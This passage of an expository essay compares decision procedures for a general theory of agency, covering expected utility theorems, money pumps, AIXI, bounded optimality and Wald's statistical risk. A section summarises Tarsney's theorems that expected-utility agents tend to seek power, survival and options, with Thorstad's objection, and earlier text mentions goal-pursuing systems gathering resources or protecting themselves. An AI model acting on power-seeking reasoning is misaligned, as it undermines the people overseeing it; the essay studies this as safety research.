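# Expected utility, expected risk or self-modelling: which decision procedure a general theory of agency should assume

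## What a theory of agency has to say about choice

A general theory of agency explains what agents are and what they tend to do, whether they are people, animals, firms or artificial systems. Several fields have developed parts of such a theory. Decision theory, which philosophers and economists share, studies which choices are rational given what an agent believes and wants. Statistics has a theory of acting on incomplete data, theoretical neuroscience has an account of how organisms perceive and move, and computer science has a mathematical model of an agent learning about an unknown environment. These fields disagree about a basic part of the theory, the agent's *decision procedure*, which is the rule by which it gets from its beliefs and aims to an act.

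Some people want a general theory of agency for practical reasons. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) start from the problem of recognising agents. Economics textbooks label the decision-makers in advance, but nobody does this for a machine learning system whose parts were trained in separate phases with different goals. Their concern is safety, because a system that competently pursues a goal may behave badly in conditions its designers did not foresee, and may gather resources or protect itself as a means to almost any end. A theory that identified such systems and predicted their behaviour would help designers avoid building them.

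Predicting what an agent will do from its goal and beliefs requires a claim about how it chooses. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a delivery drone with a friendly goal and a bad map. If the map marks a highway as the customer's address, the drone will set the pizza down in traffic. This prediction depends on the goal, the map, and the assumption that the drone does whatever would achieve its goal if its map were right. That assumption is already a rough decision procedure.

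Choice also appears in definitions of "agent". Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, define agency as the process through which an agent makes and executes decisions. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does fit the definition, since it would change the price on learning that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

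Neither definition specifies a rule of choice. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) goes further and adopts a utility-based notion of agency, on the grounds that this form underlies decision-making in humans and sophisticated artificial systems. Building the decision procedure into the definition makes predictions follow directly, but it excludes any creature that chooses by another rule, however capable it is.

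### Three senses of "decision procedure"

An act's *expected utility* is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's probabilities for them. The sentence "agents maximise expected utility" can mean three different things. It can set a *standard*, by which an act is rational if no available alternative has a higher expected utility. It can be an *as-if description* of behaviour that fits the rule, without any claim about how the agent decides. Or it can describe an *algorithm*, in which the agent actually lists the outcomes, multiplies each one's utility by its probability and adds the results.

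Suppose a shopkeeper decides each morning whether to put a rack of umbrellas out on the pavement. Setting up the rack costs 3, and on a rainy day it brings in 10. If the chance of rain is $p$, putting the rack out has an expected utility of $10p - 3$ and leaving it inside has 0, so putting it out meets the expected utility standard whenever $p$ is above 0.3. The shopkeeper has never worked this out, but follows the previous owner's note to put the rack out if the forecast is over 30 per cent. Every morning's choice meets the standard, and an economist who watched for a year could correctly describe the shopkeeper as an expected utility maximiser, even though the shopkeeper's algorithm is only to compare the forecast with the number on the note.

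Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, similarly distinguishes normative, action-guiding and interpretive uses of expected utility theory. An act can be rational by the normative theory even if the agent never used that theory to choose it. Thoma adds that expected utility could be a good standard for judging choices but a bad guide to making them, if most people are poor at working out their expected utilities and do better with simple rules of thumb.

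The difference between the three senses shows when circumstances change. If the cost of setting up rises to 5, the right threshold becomes 0.5, but the note still has 30 per cent on it, and on a morning with a 40 per cent forecast the shopkeeper's behaviour no longer fits the description. Kenton and colleagues give a similar example of a thermostat, which will not adapt if someone rewires its heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known of the rewiring. Most systems trained by reinforcement learning (training on a numerical reward) are similar, because they would behave differently only after retraining. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, and likewise the training process, but in general not the trained system on its own. A claim about an algorithm can thus be true of whatever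 produced a system but false of the system itself, as it would be in the shop if the previous owner did the arithmetic.

As-if descriptions can be too easy to satisfy. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if utility may attach to whole histories of action. If we assign a utility of 1 to the exact sequence of acts the agent performed and 0 to every other sequence, the agent is a perfect maximiser whatever it did. The description of the shopkeeper rules out some behaviour only because it ties utility to money in the till.

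The word "preference" has a related ambiguity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists think a preference is a judgement that explains a choice, while the "revealed preference" approach popular among economists equates it with choice behaviour or the disposition to choose. A theorem about preferences constrains an agent's judgements under the first reading but only its conduct under the second.

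### States, acts, outcomes and policies

The procedures at issue can all be described in one formal setting, which in its simplest version is a table. A *state* $z$ is a condition of the world that matters to the agent and lies outside its control, such as rain. An *act* $a$ is something the agent can do. Each act in each state leads to an *outcome* $o(a,z)$. The agent's *belief* $q(z)$ is a probability distribution over the states, and its *utility* $u(o)$ is a number that represents how much it values an outcome.

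Statisticians usually work with *loss* instead, a number $L(z,a)$ for how bad act $a$ is in state $z$. The plainest choice is utility with the sign reversed. Another common choice measures the shortfall from the best act for that state, also known as *regret*:

$$L(z,a)=\max_{a'}u(o(a',z))-u(o(a,z)).$$

For the original shopkeeper, leaving the rack inside on a rainy day has a loss of 7 by this measure, and putting it out on a dry day has a loss of 3.

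Most real choices come in sequences, and the agent learns as it goes. In Levine's setting, the world at step $t$ is in a *hidden state* $z_t$, which the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation $x_t$, which gives partial and noisy information about the state, and chooses an act $a_t$. The world then moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the act and chance. The *history* $h_t=(x_1,a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1},x_t)$ is everything the agent has seen and done so far. A *policy* $\pi(a\mid h)$ is a rule that gives the next act, or its probability, for every history.

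The agent also has a world-model with two parts: $p(x\mid z)$, the probability of an observation given the state, and $T(z'\mid z,a)$, the probability that act $a$ turns state $z$ into state $z'$. (The model may be wrong, as the drone's map was.) It lets the agent keep its belief up to date by Bayes's rule:

$$q_t(z)\;\propto\;p(x_t\mid z)\sum_{z'}T(z\mid z',a_{t-1})\,q_{t-1}(z').$$

The sum carries yesterday's belief forward through the expected effects of yesterday's act, and the factor in front of it then raises the weight of states that make today's observation likely. Given a policy, the same model assigns a probability to every complete course of events $\tau$, hidden states included:

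$$Q_\pi(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\;\times\;p(z_1)\,p(x_1\mid z_1)\prod_{t=2}^{N}T(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,p(x_t\mid z_t).$$

Here $p(z_1)$ is the agent's initial belief. The outcome is now the whole of $\tau$, so utility is a function $u(\tau)$. The table is the special case with one step and nothing to observe beforehand.

Levine uses this setting to compare two rival accounts of an agent, the utility maximiser and the active predictor of theoretical neuroscience. Both have a world-model, a belief and a policy. They differ in whether the belief update is exact or approximate, and in which quantity the policy is chosen to optimise. The two fields' vocabularies make this disagreement seem wider than it is.

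### Decoupled and embedded agents

In the formula for $Q_\pi(\tau)$, the factors in $p$ and $T$ express the agent's beliefs about the world, which it cannot choose, while the factor in $\pi$ is the policy it does choose. The agent computes what each candidate policy would lead to, without needing a belief about which one it will adopt. Such an agent is *decoupled*, meaning that its model of the world leaves out the agent itself.

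*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Demski and Garrabrant, illustrates the idea with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He interacts with the game only through the screen and controller, can hold all of it in his mind, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the real world and is part of the environment she wants to influence. She is smaller than that environment and made of the same material, and her own decision is one more fact about it. The best-developed theory of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner, which weighs every computable environment and picks the acts with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not itself computable, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI.

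An *embedded agent* is part of the world it reasons about. "Embedded" describes the agent's situation and "decoupled" describes its model, so an agent can be both. Every physical agent is embedded, including those that reason as Alexei does. The mismatch between model and situation is often harmless, as it is when the shopkeeper's decision has no effect on the weather.

The mismatch starts to matter when the world contains other agents that resemble this one or form expectations about it. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) respond with embedded agents that assign probabilities to "universes", each of which combines an environment with the agent's own policy, whereas a decoupled agent in their framework assigns probabilities to environments alone. An embedded agent therefore predicts its own actions along with its observations, and its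 probabilities for those actions are its *self-model*. Meulemans and colleagues describe this joint prediction as their key step towards embeddedness. It leaves some of Emmy's difficulties unresolved, because she also has to cope with a world too large for her to model in full and with the possibility of altering herself.

### A box, a safe payment and a look inside

A small decision problem illustrates all of these terms. A closed box contains a prize with probability 1/2. The agent can open the box, which pays 10 if the prize is there and 0 otherwise, or take a safe payment of 4. It can also pay 1 to find out whether the prize is there before choosing. Utility equals payoff.

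| Course of action | Prize in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Open without looking | 10 | 0 |
| Take the safe payment without looking | 4 | 4 |
| Look, then open | 9 | −1 |
| Look, then take the safe payment | 3 | 3 |

The hidden state is the content of the box, and the agent's initial belief gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. Looking produces an observation that reveals the content. Because a policy covers every history, one that begins with a look must include an instruction for each possible observation. One such policy is "Look, open the box if it holds the prize, and otherwise take the safe payment", which pays 9 or 3.

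The problem offers a gamble, a sure thing and a chance to buy information, and small changes make it harder. Without the figure of 1/2, the agent faces *unknown probabilities*, meaning it has no single probability for an event. If someone fills the box based on a prediction of the agent's choice, the contents and the choice are no longer independent, and a model that leaves out the agent can't represent this dependence.

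### Four positions and what divides them

The standard view is that an agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, given its own beliefs. A second view is that an agent minimizes its expected risk. A third is that an agent decides using an explicit model of itself, so its predictions include its own future actions. The last view is that a general theory should not assume any decision procedure, and should instead derive whatever structure agents must have from the fact that they are good at what they do.

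The word "risk" has two meanings here, with separate histories and mathematics. *Statistical risk* is expected loss given a fixed state of the world. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience that Da Costa and colleagues defend, risk measures how far the outcomes an agent predicts are from the outcomes it prefers. The agent minimises the sum of this *divergence risk* and a term for how uninformative its observations are likely to be.

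The positions are also partly compatible. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe still maximise expected reward, but they hold beliefs about themselves as well. Da Costa and colleagues argue that any reinforcement learner meeting their assumptions behaves as if it were an active inference agent with suitable predictions and preferences. This claim describes the learner's behaviour and does not specify its algorithm.

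The case for assuming no particular decision procedure starts from what an observer can check. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and Abel, assumes a level of competence and derives the existence of a world-model from it. The paper assumes competence on the grounds that it, unlike an inner model, can be measured. *Selection Theorems*, an essay by John Wentworth, considers what kind of thing a goal is, and describes utility functions as a common choice among theorists that does not seem quite right.

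One of the three questions that separate these views is whether an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. Someone who would swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay to swap C for A ends up with A again and less money. Avoiding this requires some consistency in preferences, but expected utility theory has several further conditions, and it is disputed whether an agent that violates one of them can always be exploited in a similar way.

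Another question is whether an agent can have beliefs about its own choice while making it. An agent usually evaluates an act by conditioning on performing it, which means dividing by the probability of performing it. If the agent is certain that it will not open the box, that probability is zero and the result is undefined. *Embedded Agency* shows this with a similar choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

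The last question is whether behaviour can reveal which procedure an agent uses, or even what it believes and wants. Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world-model with a goal. For example, suppose a second shopkeeper pays 5 to set up the umbrella rack and thinks forecasters understate the rain, taking a 30 per cent forecast to mean an even chance of rain. This shopkeeper puts the rack out on exactly the same mornings as the first.

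## The case for expected utility maximisation

In the notation introduced above, the standard view is that an agent chooses the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{\tau}Q_\pi(\tau)\,u(\tau).$$

In the box problem, opening the box without looking has an expected utility of $\tfrac12\cdot 10+\tfrac12\cdot 0=5$, and the safe payment has 4. An agent that looks and then acts on what it sees gets 9 or 3 with equal probability, for an average of 6, so it should pay for the look. A free look would raise the average to 7, so the information is worth 2 and the agent should pay up to that much for it. If the probability of a prize is $p$, looking averages $3+6p$ and opening averages $10p$, so looking is the best policy when $p$ is between 1/6 and 3/4, and outside that range the agent is confident enough to choose without looking.

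Expected utility maximisation is economists' standard model of choice under uncertainty, and designers of artificial agents have adopted it. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) observes that researchers conceive of virtually every algorithm for sequential decisions as a way of maximising expected utility. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* makes the stronger claim that every task requiring intelligence can naturally be formulated as expected utility maximisation.

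Defenders of expected utility maximisation have to explain why an agent should average utility over the possible outcomes rather than guard against the worst case or plan for the most likely one. Their main answer is a theorem about preferences.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem in 1944. They did not assume that agents have utilities. They started from an agent's preferences between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes. Write $A\succeq B$ if the agent finds lottery $A$ at least as good as lottery $B$, and $A\sim B$ if it finds them equally good. The mixture $\alpha A+(1-\alpha)C$ is a lottery that leads to $A$ with probability $\alpha$ and to $C$ otherwise. There are four axioms:

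- *Completeness*: for any $A$ and $B$, either $A\succeq B$ or $B\succeq A$.
- *Transitivity*: if $A\succeq B$ and $B\succeq C$, then $A\succeq C$.
- *Continuity*: if $A\succeq B\succeq C$, then $B\sim\alpha A+(1-\alpha)C$ for some probability $\alpha$.
- *Independence*: for any $C$ and any $\alpha$ above 0, $A\succeq B$ exactly when $\alpha A+(1-\alpha)C\succeq\alpha B+(1-\alpha)C$.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that, for all lotteries,

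$$A\succeq B\iff\sum_o A(o)\,u(o)\;\ge\;\sum_o B(o)\,u(o).$$

A *representation theorem* is a proof that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising some quantity. Here the quantity is expected utility, and the utility function $u$ is unique up to a *positive affine transformation*, meaning that any other function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form $au+b$ with $a>0$.

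The proof in *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) shows where the averaging comes from. It starts by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia. By continuity, the traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If that gamble gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4.

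Suppose a ticket leads to Bangkok or Amsterdam with equal probability. By independence, the traveller can replace Bangkok with its equivalent lottery without making the ticket better or worse. The ticket is therefore as good as a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam, and 3/8 is also its expected utility. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to one that gives the best outcome with some probability and the worst outcome otherwise. The traveller prefers whichever lottery gives the best outcome with higher probability after this reduction.

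The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would represent the traveller's preferences equally well, since Bangkok is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Only the relative distances between utilities are meaningful, so the theorem gives no basis for claiming that one traveller would enjoy Cardiff more than another would.

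The theorem also does not require an agent to be indifferent to risk. In the box problem we assumed that utility equals payoff, but an agent whose utility is the square root of its payoff also satisfies the axioms. For this agent, the safe payment has a utility of 2 and opening the box has an expected utility of about 1.6, so it takes the safe payment if it cannot look.

Each axiom has its critics. Some philosophers reject completeness because an agent may have no settled view about two very different options. Continuity looks wrong to people who would refuse any risk of death, however small, for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the same people would presumably accept the small risk of death in crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill.

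### Savage's derivation of probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the probabilities in a lottery are given, like the box's probability of 1/2. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit has no given probability for the weather. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that an agent's preferences can determine its probabilities as well as its utilities.

Savage's agent ranks *acts*, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. He imposed six conditions on the ranking:

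- It is complete and transitive.
- When two acts have the same outcome in some states, the agent ignores those states in comparing them. This is the *sure-thing principle*, Savage's counterpart to independence.
- How the agent ranks outcomes does not depend on which state it is in.
- Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
- The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
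- The states divide finely enough that changing an act's outcome in any one small group of them never reverses a strict preference.

If the agent's ranking of acts meets these conditions, it matches the ranking by expected utility for exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique in the same sense as before.

The probabilities come from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose that, for the same prize, it would rather bet on the box being full than on a fair coin landing heads, but would rather bet on at least one head in two tosses than on the box being full. Its probability for a full box then lies between 1/2 and 3/4, and comparisons with longer runs of tosses narrow this range to a single number. An agent that meets Savage's conditions therefore never faces unknown probabilities, because its preferences determine a probability for a full box even if it knows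 nothing about how the box was filled.

This result requires a great many preferences. The agent must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including one that gives it a miserable wet stroll when there is no rain. Nobody could perform such an act. (Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker later built a framework without such acts, in which an agent's preferences apply to propositions.)

### What inconsistent preferences cost

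Both theorems apply only to agents that satisfy the axioms, and an agent might not care whether it does. The usual reply is that breaking them leads to losses, and the standard example is the cycle of swaps mentioned earlier. If the agent starts with A and will pay 1 for each swap, after three trades it has A again and is 3 poorer, even though it preferred what it received to what it gave up each time. It would have done better to refuse all three offers, and it can see this without deciding which of A, B and C is best. Decision theorists call such an agent a *money pump* because a trader can repeat the cycle to take more of its money.

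Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that other departures from expected utility also leave an agent with less than it could have had. Inconsistent beliefs are one example. Someone who thinks a coin has a 60 per cent chance of heads and a 70 per cent chance of tails will value a promise of 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails at $0.6\cdot0.8+0.7\cdot0.8=1.04$ apples. This person would trade a whole apple for the promise and be certain to lose 0.2 apples.

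Waste can occur without any trader. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save more people with the same money. Once he has removed all such waste, his decisions will look as though he had put a single price on a life, except where a purchase is too large for his budget. He may never have thought of a price, so the argument, like the representation theorems, supports an as-if description of his behaviour.

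Independence is harder to defend than transitivity, because many people knowingly violate it. In a version of a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin toss beforehand may leave the person with nothing, so independence requires the preferences to match.

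Yudkowsky turns this pattern into a money pump with a switch that selects the gamble. Before the coin lands, the person pays a penny to move the switch from the $1 million gamble to the $5 million one. If the coin lands favourably, the person faces the original choice, prefers the sure million, and pays another penny to move the switch back. The person would have saved money by leaving the switch alone, however the coin landed. The pump depends on the person failing to plan ahead, since someone who foresaw the second payment could decline to make the first.

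Yudkowsky concludes that expected utility is the "one obvious candidate" for an interim account of good decisions, since no comparable collection of theorems supports any rival. He grants that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation to achieve. But he thinks a sufficiently powerful machine would still look consistent to people, because they could not spot its remaining mistakes.

### Competition and training

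An argument that maximising expected utility is good for an agent does not show that agents will do it. Levine suggests that competition may, over time, favour agents that behave like maximisers, even if nobody designed them to, because agents with exploitable preferences lose resources to their competitors.

How much coherence competition selects for depends on the agent's surroundings. A firm with cyclic preferences can survive if nobody ever offers it the whole cycle of trades, and competition puts no pressure on preferences that never affect the firm's trades. The philosopher Christian Tarsney assumes expected utility maximisation in his work on power-seeking, but he is sceptical of this justification for it.

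A more direct argument for artificial agents is that reinforcement learning has an explicit objective, since developers adjust the agent to earn more reward. Levine cautions that the trained agent often does not adopt this reward as its own utility, especially in conditions unlike those of its training. The argument therefore supports a claim about the training process better than one about the trained agent.

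### AIXI as an ideal agent

Theorists also value the assumption for what they can build on it. Savage's agent must have some probabilities, but his conditions leave it free to choose almost any. Hutter's AIXI fills this gap by supplying probabilities for every environment that a computer program could simulate. At each step $k$ the agent acts, then receives an observation $x_k$ and a reward $r_k$. With $N$ steps in all, its rule is

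$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_N}\sum_{x_N r_N}\bigl(r_k+\cdots+r_N\bigr)\sum_{e}2^{-\ell(e)}.$$

The last sum runs over every program $e$ that, given the agent's acts $a_1,\ldots,a_N$, would output the observations and rewards $x_1r_1,\ldots,x_Nr_N$, so it excludes programs that contradict the agent's experience. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment. A program of length $\ell(e)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(e)}$, so one that is ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. The remaining sums average over what the agent might observe next, and the maxima reflect the assumption that it will also choose its later acts well.

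The agent explores without any special instruction to do so, as in the box problem. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI investigates its surroundings for as long as it expects the information to raise its later rewards, and then stops. They also explain that AIXI gets the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, although an agent built for one environment may beat it there. AIXI is defined to maximise that average, so the guarantee is interesting only to the extent that the weights are reasonable.

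The weights depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Translating between two languages adds only a fixed length, and theorists often treat the difference as negligible in the long run. Genewein and colleagues accept that it may matter in practice. They also raise the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to work in this one.

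AIXI is not computable, but algorithms can approximate it more closely with more computing power. The straightforward algorithms need rapidly growing resources for small gains. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) therefore describes AIXI as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

### Predicting power-seeking

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses expected utility to make predictions about agents whose goals nobody knows. Some researchers fear that advanced AI systems will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, and Tarsney wanted to see how much of this idea he could prove.

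Tarsney's agent moves through a finite decision tree whose branches are either its own choices or chance events with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of at least three outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will continue to do so with the same utilities. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random under three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change how probable an assignment is, every range of utility functions must have a positive probability, and the probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes must be zero.

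An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some further ones, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. Suppose one position lets the agent pick outcome 1 or 2, and a second lets it pick 1, 2 or 3. If the agent has a single favourite outcome, there is a 1/3 chance that it is outcome 3, in which case the agent chooses the second position. If its favourite is outcome 1 or 2, the two positions are equally good and it picks one at random. It therefore chooses the more powerful position two times in three.

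The result is stronger if the wider position extends the agent's options in every direction, so that the agent can always shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. A random agent then chooses that position with probability 1, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. These results cover survival and free information in idealised form. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, and an agent that learns something can always ignore it, so neither loses any options. The proofs rely on the fact that an expected utility maximiser values a position by the best lottery available there, so adding lotteries cannot lower the position's value.

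Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank all such cases and still predict what a random agent is more likely to do. In an example with three outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and face even odds on the other two. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the rest. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 prefers the second, which gives it 3/5 rather than 1/2. Which position the agent will probably choose therefore depends on which type is more common, and someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals can't tell which that is.

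The prediction is firmest for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost at will. An expected utility maximiser will find such power attractive unless its prospects are already very good or it would have to give up a great deal to gain that power. If even the strongest agents have to live among many others, as people do now, the theorems support much weaker predictions.

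Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting catastrophe from the usefulness of power. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To predict catastrophe, one must show that AI systems would want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in order to get it. Tarsney does not claim to show this, and he gives no argument that the goals of real systems will resemble random draws. He establishes a tendency that follows from expected utility maximisation when nothing else is known about the agent, and what developers know about a system's training could outweigh it.

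### Judging programs instead of acts

The most obvious objection is that no real agent can do the computation. With ten possible acts and ten possible observations at each step, there are $10^{20}$ possible histories after ten steps. Ortega and colleagues note that efficient methods exist for an agent that knows how its environment works and can see its current state. If it lacks either advantage, nobody has an efficient method for finding the exact best policy.

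One reply is that expected utility can be a useful standard even if no agent fully meets it. An agent that never thinks of looking into the box will miss the best policy, but opening the box still has higher expected utility than taking the safe payment. Ortega and colleagues describe many practical algorithms as approximations to this "gold standard".

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, considered the standard itself inadequate, because no program can satisfy it outside trivial environments. A chess program that searches every line to the end will find the right move, but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. Asking the program to choose the best computation within its time limit does not solve the problem, since that choice also takes time and is often harder than choosing a move. They proposed to look for the best program a given machine can run:

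$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal L_M}V(l,M,\mathbf E).$$

Here $\mathcal L_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, $\mathbf E$ is a set of environments with a probability for each, and $V$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on $M$ in those environments. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if it runs a program that maximises $V$. The machine's limits are part of the definition, so at least one available program always meets the standard.

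Russell and Subramanian give an example with three methods for choosing an act, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and yield acts worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within the next 10 seconds, and an agent that has finished no method by then gets nothing. A program that runs only the 7-second method finishes in time with probability 0.3 and averages 0.21. One that runs only the 5-second method finishes with probability 0.5 and averages 0.25. No sequence of the three methods averages more than that, so the program that produces the best acts when it finishes is not the best program to run.

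By this standard, the shopkeeper's note is a reasonably good decision procedure because it takes only a moment to apply. If the cost of setting up the rack changed every week, a slower procedure that recalculated the threshold might score higher.

In this account, expected utility still measures a program's success. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as part of the problem the designer has to solve, and the program need not represent utilities or satisfy the axioms. If an agent will rarely meet a trader who could exploit a cycle in its preferences, and checking for cycles would slow down every other decision, the best program may leave the cycle in place. We therefore cannot infer that an agent's preferences are consistent just from knowing that it is bounded-optimal. We would have to study its machine and its environment to find out.

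## Minimising expected loss when probabilities are known or missing

The view that agents minimise expected risk is hard to assess until we settle what "risk" means. Besides statistical risk and the divergence risk of active inference, there is a third sense, which economists use, meaning the spread of a gamble's outcomes or how bad the worst of them are. The safe payment in the box problem has no risk in the economists' sense, but its statistical risk is 6 if loss is the shortfall from the prize of 10.

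When the probabilities are known, minimising average statistical risk is the same as maximising expected utility. The two views differ when the agent has no probabilities to average with.

### Statistical risk and Bayes risk

Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1940s, studied how to act on data when the state of the world is unknown. For a single observation $x$ followed by an act, his risk function is

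$$R(z,\pi)=\sum_x p(x\mid z)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,L(z,a).$$

The formula holds the state $z$ fixed and averages over the data the agent might receive and any randomness in its policy. Averaging again, over the agent's prior probabilities for the states, gives the *Bayes risk*:

$$r(q,\pi)=\sum_z q(z)\,R(z,\pi).$$

In the box problem, let the loss be 10 minus the payoff, and let "look first" mean looking and then opening the box only if it holds the prize.

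| Policy | Loss if prize | Loss if empty | Bayes risk at 1/2 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look first | 1 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Open without looking | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Take the safe payment | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Ranking the policies by their Bayes risks of 4, 5 and 6 must give the same order as ranking them by their expected utilities of 6, 5 and 4, because average loss is 10 minus average payoff.

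Here, looking always reveals the contents, so risk and loss coincide. If the look were right only 80 per cent of the time, the agent would sometimes leave a full box shut or open an empty one. Its risk would be $0.8\cdot1+0.2\cdot7=2.2$ with a prize and $0.8\cdot7+0.2\cdot11=7.8$ without. The Bayes risk would be 5, no lower than if the agent opened the box without looking.

### The complete class theorem

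Wald's approach lets an agent discard some policies without a prior. One policy *dominates* another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A policy that no other dominates is *admissible*. Tossing a coin to decide between opening the box and taking the safe payment has a risk of 3 if there is a prize and 8 if there isn't. Looking first has risks of 1 and 7, so it dominates the coin toss, which is inadmissible whatever the chance of a prize.

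The *complete class theorem* connects admissibility with priors. In the finite case, every admissible policy minimises Bayes risk for some prior (Duanmu and Roy, 2016, *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*). Conversely, a policy that minimises Bayes risk is admissible if the prior gives every state a positive probability. Otherwise, the policy could do needlessly badly in a state that the prior rules out.

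The geometric proof represents each policy as a point, with its risk given a prize on the horizontal axis and its risk given an empty box on the vertical. Randomising between two policies gives the points on the line segment between them, so the set is convex. The admissible policies lie on its lower-left edge. A prior corresponds to what *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) describes as a supporting hyperplane, which in two dimensions is a straight line that touches the edge without cutting into the set. If the prior probability of a prize is $p$, the line has slope $-p/(1-p)$.

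In our example, the edge runs from opening at $(0,10)$ to looking at $(1,7)$ and then to the safe payment at $(6,6)$. Its two segments have slopes of $-3$ and $-1/5$, which correspond to priors of 3/4 and 1/6, the probabilities at which the expected utility maximiser changed its choice.

*On Experiments* (2025) concludes that picking an admissible rule is equivalent to picking a prior and minimising Bayes risk against it. For finite problems, this is right as a description of how an agent behaves, but the agent may not hold that prior. An agent that takes the safe payment because it fears an empty box acts as if its probability for a prize were below 1/6, though it may have no such opinion. The theorem also doesn't determine which prior to use, and all three policies in the table are admissible. It isn't an independent argument for averaging either, because Wald's risk function already averages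 losses over the data.

With infinitely many states, the connection between being admissible and being optimal for some prior can fail. Estimating a quantity by the mean of normally distributed measurements is admissible, but it is optimal only for a "prior" spread evenly over the whole number line, which can't add up to 1. There may even be no admissible policies. In an example from Duanmu and Roy, an agent must name a number greater than 0 and at most 1, and loses that amount, so naming half as much would always be better.

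*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) gives three conditions under which an agent can still restrict itself to Bayes policies without doing worse in any state: the states form a compact set, risk varies continuously with the state, and the set of achievable risks is closed from below. Duanmu and Roy recover a version of this result without these conditions by allowing priors with infinitesimal probabilities, which ordinary probability functions do not have.

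### Preparing for the worst state

An agent with no prior could use the *minimax* rule, which chooses the policy whose largest risk is smallest. With loss measured as above, it selects the safe payment, which never loses more than 6. *Minimax regret* applies the same rule to the shortfall from the best achievable result in each state. Under this rule, the agent looks first, because it will fall short by only 1 whether or not there is a prize.

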